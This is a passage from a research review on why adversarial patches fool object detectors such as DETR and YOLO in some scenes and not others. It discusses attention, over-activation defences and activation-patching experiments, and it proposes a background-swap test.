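Images with more tokens are not always safer, even though softmax spreads attention over more keys. DETR's ordinary versions have at least 625 tokens and the DC5 versions at least 2,500. If all other keys had a logit of 0, a key with a logit of 8 would receive 83% of the weight with 625 tokens and 54% with 2,500. But Lovisotto and colleagues found that doubling the grid resolution made R50 more vulnerable to attention patches and R101 less so. The logit that a patch can reach evidently varies between networks, and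 that can matter more than the number of competing keys.

Some evidence suggests that the queries do not always point in similar directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* that trying to attract all queries is inefficient because background and object features differ too much. Their patches target the queries from object regions instead. If they are right, a patch's effect could depend on how similar the objects in a scene are to those the attacker used to make the patch.

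However, this does not yet explain why results vary across scenes, because Lovisotto and colleagues report average mAP and show attention weights for selected images. A researcher could test the explanation by placing one fixed patch in many scenes, recording the attention weight it receives from the queries on each object, and checking whether that weight predicts the drop in the object's logit better than the object's logit without the patch does.

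### Newer transformer detectors

Many later detectors replace dot-product attention with deformable attention, which does not compare each query with every key. It uses the query's own features to predict a few sampling points, often four, and a weight for each:

output = Σₖ Aₖ x(p + Δpₖ)

Here p is a reference point for the query, Δpₖ is the offset to the k-th sampling point, x is the feature there, and Aₖ is its weight. A patch's features enter the sum only if at least one of the query's sampling points falls on the patch, so a suitable key isn't enough for the patch to receive attention from the query.

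In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found that patches aimed at dot-product attention did little damage to Deformable DETR, even at the largest size tested, 48 × 48 pixels in a 768 × 768 image. Patches that also moved the sampling points reduced AP to 0%. The study used only 40 COCO images and did not limit how much the pixels inside the patch could change. If pixel values could leave the valid colour range, as in the original DPatch, a printed patch would probably be weaker.

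In these tests, several patches spread evenly over the image worked better than the same number at random positions. Alam and colleagues attribute the benefit of adding patches to the shorter distance between each location and the nearest patch. With deformable attention, a patch in an otherwise favourable scene might fail because it is too far from the object's sampling points.

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked both kinds of attention without a patch. They changed every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, choosing the changes to disturb the attention of tokens inside detected objects. They compared four kinds of disturbance on the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set. DINO is a newer detector with deformable attention.

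| Intended change to attention | mAP, DETR-R50 | mAP, DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 42.1% | 56.8% |
| None (random noise) | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 0.97% | 4.73% |
| Order of weights reversed | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Main peak moved to the least-attended location | 2.48% | 1.59% |
| Weights shuffled | 2.58% | 9.22% |

Detection still collapsed when the weight was spread equally, with no dominant location. An attack that disrupts these detectors' attention can therefore make them fail without drawing that attention to one place.

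Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, which goes further than their evidence. Their changes pass through the feature extractor before reaching the attention layers, so they also alter the values being averaged. Random noise is a weak control because it is not optimised to do anything. A better control would be an equally faint change optimised to disturb the features while leaving the attention weights intact. Jayasundara and colleagues also point out that an earlier attack, AFOG, disrupted attention even though it targeted only the detections, so disrupted attention could be partly a symptom of an attack.

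There is little evidence about how patches affect transformers and other detectors that predict objects as a set in varied real scenes. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review of 107 papers, found 26 that used a specific detector architecture. Of those, 21 used some version of YOLO, and only four included one of these detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) concluded that attention gives detectors no extra protection from adversarial attacks, but it tested attacks on whole images, not patches.

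### Whether a large attention weight explains a missed object

An attention layer multiplies each location's weight by its value, so the weight alone does not show how much the location contributes to the output. A location with 1% of the weight and a value of 200 contributes 2, while one with 99% of the weight and a value of 1 contributes 0.99. If all locations had the same value, the weights would not affect the output. DETR also adds each token's earlier features back after the attention step, so a token keeps some of its own information even when nearly all its attention weight is on a patch.

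Researchers first used text models to debate whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often substitute very different attention weights without changing a model's prediction much. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights had been chosen separately for each input, so a trained model might not produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. Neither paper covers object detectors, but the dispute shows why an attention map can't settle what caused a prediction.

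Attention maps can also miss successful attacks. Lovisotto and colleagues usually found large changes in attention in the last layer of the image classifiers they tested, but some patches caused a wrong label with only minor changes there. A patch can act through an earlier layer, so a researcher who looks only at the last one may wrongly conclude that attention played no part.

Lovisotto and colleagues provide the best evidence that the captured token matters. They ran DETR on the patched image but replaced the one token that the attention attack targeted with the same token from the clean image. The table gives mAP for 64-pixel patches before and after the replacement.

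| Version of DETR | Clean | Detection patch: before / after | Combined patch: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00% | 34.91% / 38.96% | 21.03% / 51.85% |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25% | 17.67% / 17.51% | 7.34% / 52.92% |
| R101 | 54.41% | 31.76% / 33.35% | 2.07% / 48.85% |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74% | 34.71% / 35.67% | 4.19% / 56.61% |

With the combined patches, restoring the single token at the patch's centre recovered between 89% and nearly 100% of the lost mAP. With the patches that targeted only the detector's output, it recovered at most 22%, and nothing on one version. Those patches must have worked mainly through other tokens. They may still have affected attention through those tokens, because a patch changes several neighbouring ones.

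Lovisotto and colleagues suggest why ordinary patches might not exploit attention much. They calculated that a small change in the input typically affects an attention layer about 20 times less through the weights than through the values. A key with 0.1% of the weight barely gains any when its logit rises slightly, so an optimiser that follows small improvements gets little signal to keep raising it. A patch that wasn't designed to target attention may therefore succeed or fail in a scene for reasons unrelated to how much weight it receives.

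Even for the combined patches, the replacement test does not isolate the effect of attention weights. Restoring the token changes both its key and its value, so the recovery could come from returning the weights to normal, removing a harmful value, or both. Restoring the key and the value separately would distinguish these possibilities.

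## Testing explanations with the detector's internal activations

When Lovisotto and colleagues changed one step of DETR's calculation by putting back a clean token, the detections returned. Most studies of what an attack does inside a detector only compare the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next, with and without the attack. This can show where the two runs start to differ, but a difference in activations doesn't necessarily affect the score.

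### Comparing clean and attacked images

Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues (2022) built *DetectorDetective*, an interactive tool that shows how Faster R-CNN processes an image and an attacked version of it. Users can inspect the feature pyramid, the region proposal network, and the final head that scores and labels the boxes. The pyramid represents the image at five scales, from P2 (finest) to P6 (coarsest).

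The researchers examine three examples. In one, the attack makes the detector report cars in the sky around a kite. The P2 activations follow the kite in the clean image but are scattered across the sky in the attacked one, so the change is visible before the detector proposes regions. In another, the attack moves the box around a train. The P2 features look alike in both versions, but the box adjustments at P6 differ. In the last, the attack makes the detector label a bear as a dog. Objectness at P6 hardly changes, but the P2 response to the lower half of the bear's face weakens.

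Vellaichamy and colleagues describe P6 as a later module than P2, but a feature pyramid builds its finer levels partly from its coarser ones. The train example therefore shows a change at a coarse scale, not one that arose late in processing. The comparison also covers only three selected images, and the attack changed every pixel slightly instead of adding a patch. It might be more informative for a patch, because the changes would start at a known place and spread from there.

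### Unusually large activations

One common idea is that a patch produces activations so large that they overwhelm those of everything else, as *DoPa* (2019) proposed for convolutional networks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured this on image classifiers. Let f(i, j) be the feature vector at one location, meaning the activations of all channels there, and let ‖f‖ be its length, or norm. Their measure is

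R = max ‖f_patched(i, j) − f_clean(i, j)‖ / mean ‖f_clean(i, j)‖

If R is 3, the patch changed the vector at the most affected location by three times the length of an average clean vector. For a patch covering 5% of the image, the average R in ResNet-50 rose from 1.05 at the end of the first main stage to 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of the next three. In the earlier layers, Yu and colleagues used the mean change at the patch's centre instead of the maximum.

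Yu and colleagues attribute the large values to the last step of these classifiers, which averages the feature vectors over the whole image. Suppose there are 49 locations and each contributes one unit of evidence for "dog". A patch that affects only 20 of them has to shift the balance by about 2.5 units at each to change the answer. Because a patch's influence fades with distance, the change has to be large near the patch. From this, they estimated that a successful universal patch needs an R of at least 2.2, and 99.2% of the images they tested exceeded that value.

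They also intervened, by shortening any vector that was much longer than average:

f_clipped = f × min(1, α × mean‖f‖ / ‖f‖)

With α = 2 and an average length of 10, a vector of length 34 shrinks to 20 and keeps its direction. Shrinking long vectors this way made several classifiers more robust to patches, even when the attacker knew about the defence, which is good evidence that the vectors' length contributed to the attack. But the argument doesn't carry over directly to detectors, because a detector such as YOLO doesn't average the whole image into one answer. A patch can therefore hide an object by changing the few features that determine its boxes.

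In *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues applied a related idea to detectors. Their defence, Z-Mask, uses Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from its mean, to look for connected areas of abnormal activation in shallow and deep layers. It then masks the corresponding pixels. They report that it outperformed earlier defences against both digital and printed patches. *SpaNN* (2025), which was tested on YOLOv2, also looks for clusters of strong activations, but in a single shallow layer.

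Later results for Z-Mask were mixed. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, it raised the mean AP for people under attack from 30.74% to 56.71% across 11 detectors, but seven of the eight other defences did better. It worked well on YOLOv3, where mean AP rose from 28.40% to 77.26%. On Deformable DETR, AP was still only 6.43% against the most damaging attack. Even the successes show only that abnormal activations often reveal where the patch is, because masking a patch removes its effect however the patch works. The best defence in the benchmark, NutNet, finds patches with a generative model of images instead.

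Natural-looking patches are harder to reconcile with over-activation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of defending against them to their data distribution rather than to high-frequency detail, which researchers had commonly blamed. A patch that resembles ordinary image content may hide a person without producing activations that stand out.

*AdvSerial* also found that a stronger attack need not produce larger activations. Its clothing texture produced a mean feature magnitude of 3.21 on YOLOv2, compared with 3.42 to 3.63 for three rival patterns. The paper concludes that the texture suppresses the features of a person instead of drawing the detector's response to itself. But it gives no figure for ordinary clothing in this comparison, so the texture's activations could still be larger than normal. An average over the whole image could also hide a few very large values.

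### What a plot of features can and can't show

*AdvSerial* offers more direct evidence that a pattern's effect on the detector's internal features varies with the scene. The researchers collected 525 real images of people wearing the pattern and 525 of people without it, and extracted YOLOv5's features just before the final detection layer. They reduced these features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together on a plot.

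The texture lowered mean confidence from 84.30% to 39.38%, and confidence fell below the detection threshold of 0.5 in 392 of the 525 images. On the plot, images from similar scenes formed clusters. In some clusters, the points for images with and without the texture nearly overlapped, while in others they were clearly separate. The researchers suggest that the texture changed the features less in the scenes where the points overlapped.

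This would help explain uneven success if most of the 133 people the detector still found were in the overlapping clusters. *AdvSerial* reports confidence for the whole collection but not for each cluster, so the plot doesn't show whether they were.

A t-SNE plot is also a poor measure of how much a pattern affects the detector's score. t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods but distorts longer distances, and its layout can change with its settings. More importantly, it treats features alike whether or not they affect the score. Suppose an object's logit is 3a, where a is one feature, and a second feature, b, has no effect. Changing b by 10 moves the image ten times as far in feature space as lowering a by 1, but only the change in a affects the logit, lowering it by 3.

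Any new shirt would change the features too, so the plot should include a third group of images with a plain or random pattern. A better test would also measure the change between matched pairs of images in the original feature space and check whether it predicts the drop in the person's logit. Even a strong correlation would not show that the change in features caused the drop.

### Swapping activations between two runs

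Activation patching can test for such a cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as running a model on one input while overwriting some of its activations with those from a run on another input. The technique is unrelated to adversarial patches, so "swapping activations" is a less confusing name here.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter stores the activations from the Paris run, then repeats the Rome run with one of them copied in. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two answers.

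For a detector, the two inputs could be the same scene with and without an adversarial patch. A standard measure, given in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), becomes

recovery = (ℓ_swap − ℓ_attacked) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_attacked)

where ℓ is the object's logit. If the logit is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the attacked run and 2.0 after the swap, the recovery is 3/4, or 75%. The experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues worked in this way, although they measured mAP instead of a single object's logit.

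Researchers can copy activations from the clean run into the attacked run, or the other way round. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the two directions test different things. Suppose a patch damages two groups of features, and damage to either group is enough to hide the object. Copying one clean group into the attacked run doesn't restore the detection, because the other group is still damaged, but copying either damaged group into the clean run hides the object. An experimenter who tried only the first direction, one group at a time, might wrongly conclude that neither group mattered.

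Restoring an activation often recovers only part of the correct output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped the tokens of individual objects in a vision transformer that counts shapes. In one test with three shapes, restoring a rectangle's token in the middle layers raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to the correct 3, so the full count evidently depended on more than that token.

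### Interventions inside detectors and robots

Two studies from 2026 intervened inside detectors but did not use adversarial patches. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (Pham, 2026) studied artificially degraded driving photographs. Training a detector to imitate the features of clean images improved it overall but made it lose some objects. Pham then shifted the features of YOLO11s in a direction meant to supply useful information that this training had missed. This brought back lost objects much more often than random changes of the same size did, so the direction of the change mattered.

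Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, show why the choice of measurement matters. Detectors such as DETR produce each box from a slot called a query, and the queries exchange information. They blocked the best query for an object from influencing the second-best, and compared this with blocking its influence on an unrelated query. The quality of the second-best box, measured as class score times IoU, rose by 0.096 on DETR and 0.037 on DINO, while the average quality over all objects fell by 0.006 and 0.009. When they matched boxes to objects again, the loss on DETR was no longer distinguishable from zero, but most of the loss on DINO remained. A swap experiment should therefore record the final detections as well as the score of one chosen box.

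The closest intervention aimed at adversarial patches was in robot-control models. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features chosen from a large set. They switched a patch on and off while a simulated robot worked, and selected the feature whose activity most consistently tracked the patch. They then subtracted part of this feature:

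h′ = h − g λ z d

Here h is the original activation vector, z is how active the feature is, d is the feature's direction, and λ sets how strongly the feature is suppressed. The gate g is 1 when a separate classifier detects a patch and 0 otherwise.

The table shows how often one of the models, π0.5, completed its task. An interval is ten consecutive frames.

| Patch visible | No intervention | Suppress when detected | Always suppress |
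|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Throughout | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

With ten intervals, suppression recovered 6.4 of the 28.4 points lost to the patch, or about 23%. The 2.4-point gain with three intervals could easily be due to chance, since each test used only 500 attempts. On SmolVLA, the other model, the gains were only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and suppression lowered success by 4.8 points without a patch.

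Suppressing the feature didn't help when the patch was always visible, so the feature probably indicates that a patch is present more than it transmits the damage. It must also carry information the robot needs, because suppressing it all the time did great harm. In the control, suppressing some randomly chosen features also helped, though less, and suppressing others reduced success.

The intervention was not specific to optimised patterns either. An ordinary picture of a robot gripper, shown for ten intervals, reduced success to 4.4%, and suppression raised it to 33.6%, a much larger recovery than with the adversarial patch. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a measure that would help here by comparing how much removing a feature changes its intended target with how much it changes everything else.

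### A test with one scene where the patch works and one where it fails

There seems to be no published experiment that swaps a detector's activations between a scene where a patch hides an object and a scene where it doesn't. The following design is a proposal.

It starts from the background-swap design, in which only the background changes. The patch hides the object on background A and fails on background B. The experimenter repeats each run on B, with the adversarial patch and with the plain one, but replaces the activations of one region, at one layer, with those from A with the same kind of patch. The region can be the background, the patch or the object. These invented logits show the calculation for a background swap:

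| Run | Plain patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Background A | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Background B | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Background B, with background activations from A | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Replacing the plain patch with the adversarial one lowers the logit by 3.5 on A and by 1.0 on B, so the patch-by-background interaction, D, is 2.5. Swapping the background activations at that layer lowers the logit by 1.5 with the adversarial patch and by 0.3 with the plain one. The difference, 1.2, is 48% of D, so about half of the adversarial patch's extra effect on A passed through those activations.

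The results at the input and the last layer are known in advance. Swapping the background at the input must account for all of D, because the object and patch have the same pixels in both scenes. Swapping the object region at the last layer of a detector such as YOLO must account for almost all of D, because the object's score comes from the features in that region. Only the middle layers can show which route the effect takes, so the table gives the predicted effect of copying activations from A into B at those layers.

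| Explanation | Background | Patch region | Object region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection margin | Same change with either patch | Same change with either patch | Same change with either patch |
| Contextual features | Much larger drop with the adversarial patch | Little extra drop | Extra drop grows as context reaches the object |
| Saliency, if A makes the patch's features stronger | Little extra drop | Much larger drop with the adversarial patch | Extra drop grows in later layers |
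| Attention | Extra drop if B's background competes for attention | Extra drop if A strengthens the patch's key | Extra drop appears after the attention layer |

Projected size isn't in the table because the patch is the same size in both scenes. It would be difficult to test this way because an object photographed from farther away covers fewer locations, so its activations no longer line up with those from the closer photo. Lighting is easier to test. The experimenter could photograph one scene in bright and dim light with a fixed camera and swap only the activations in the patch region. If the patch fails because bright light destroys its pattern, replacing its activations with those from the dimmer photo should make it work again.

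An activation's region does not show which part of the image its information came from. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the place where a vision transformer's feature is active is often not the part of the image that caused it. In a detector, too, the activations over an object contain information from its surroundings by the middle layers. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) found that even confident detections can depend partly on pixels outside the bounding box. The experimenter should therefore repeat the swap at many layers and plot its effect by layer for each region.

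Detectors also pass information along parallel routes. If the experimenter swaps only one level of a feature pyramid, the original information may still reach the head through another level, making the swap seem to have no effect. The experimenter therefore needs to swap all levels together.

A swap may create a combination of activations that no real image would produce, and it leaves an artificial edge where the regions meet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such states can mislead and recommends control swaps. A suitable control would copy activations between two backgrounds on which the patch fails. If this swap also hides the object, the edge or the unrealistic combination may be responsible. Pham's random changes of equal size would be another good control.

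These measurements should take a manageable amount of compute, because detectors designed for live video process many images per second. Each measurement needs another run of the network, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes as computationally demanding for large models with many components. A detector with 20 layers of interest, three regions and two kinds of patch would need 120 extra runs per pair of scenes, or 12,000 for 100 pairs.

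### What separate swaps can miss

Swapping one region at a time may miss an effect that requires swapping two together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analysed this problem in language models. When an experimenter changes one component, the network recalculates the components that depend on it, so separate swaps reach only some of the possible combinations. By their measure, the kind of interaction they were looking for would have been more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs when they changed both components together.

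In the detector test, replacing the background activations at one layer also changes the patch region in the layers that follow. To separate the two, the experimenter can hold the patch region at chosen values in those later layers. Kadu and colleagues' four-point contrast then becomes

T = ℓ(both replaced) − ℓ − ℓ(patch region replaced) + ℓ(neither replaced)

Suppose the logit is 2.0 with nothing replaced, 1.6 with only the background replaced, 1.5 with only the patch region replaced, and −0.5 with both replaced. Replacing the background alone lowers the logit by 0.4 and replacing the patch region alone lowers it by 0.5, so neither looks important, but replacing both lowers it by 2.5. T is −1.6. We would expect this pattern if a patch works only beside a particular object, like the traffic cone in *SwitchPatch*.

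Kadu and colleagues found that such interactions can be small in practice. In a well-studied part of GPT-2 small, the contrast was typically 2.62% of the component's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A follow-up on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but most results for control components were too close to numerical noise to compare. These results don't establish how large the interactions would be in a detector under attack.

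They also recommend choosing hypotheses and measurements before looking at the results. That matters here because, with 20 layers and three regions, some swap is likely to produce a striking result by chance. The experimenter could choose the layers using one set of scenes and test them on another.

Even a large, repeatable effect from the background activations would not show what they represent. They might represent a harbour or a street, or just a texture that happens to strengthen the patch. Repeating the swap with scrambled background photographs would help to distinguish these possibilities. If activations from a scrambled harbour stopped the detector from finding a boat as effectively as those from an intact one, the effect would not depend on the detector recognising the scene.
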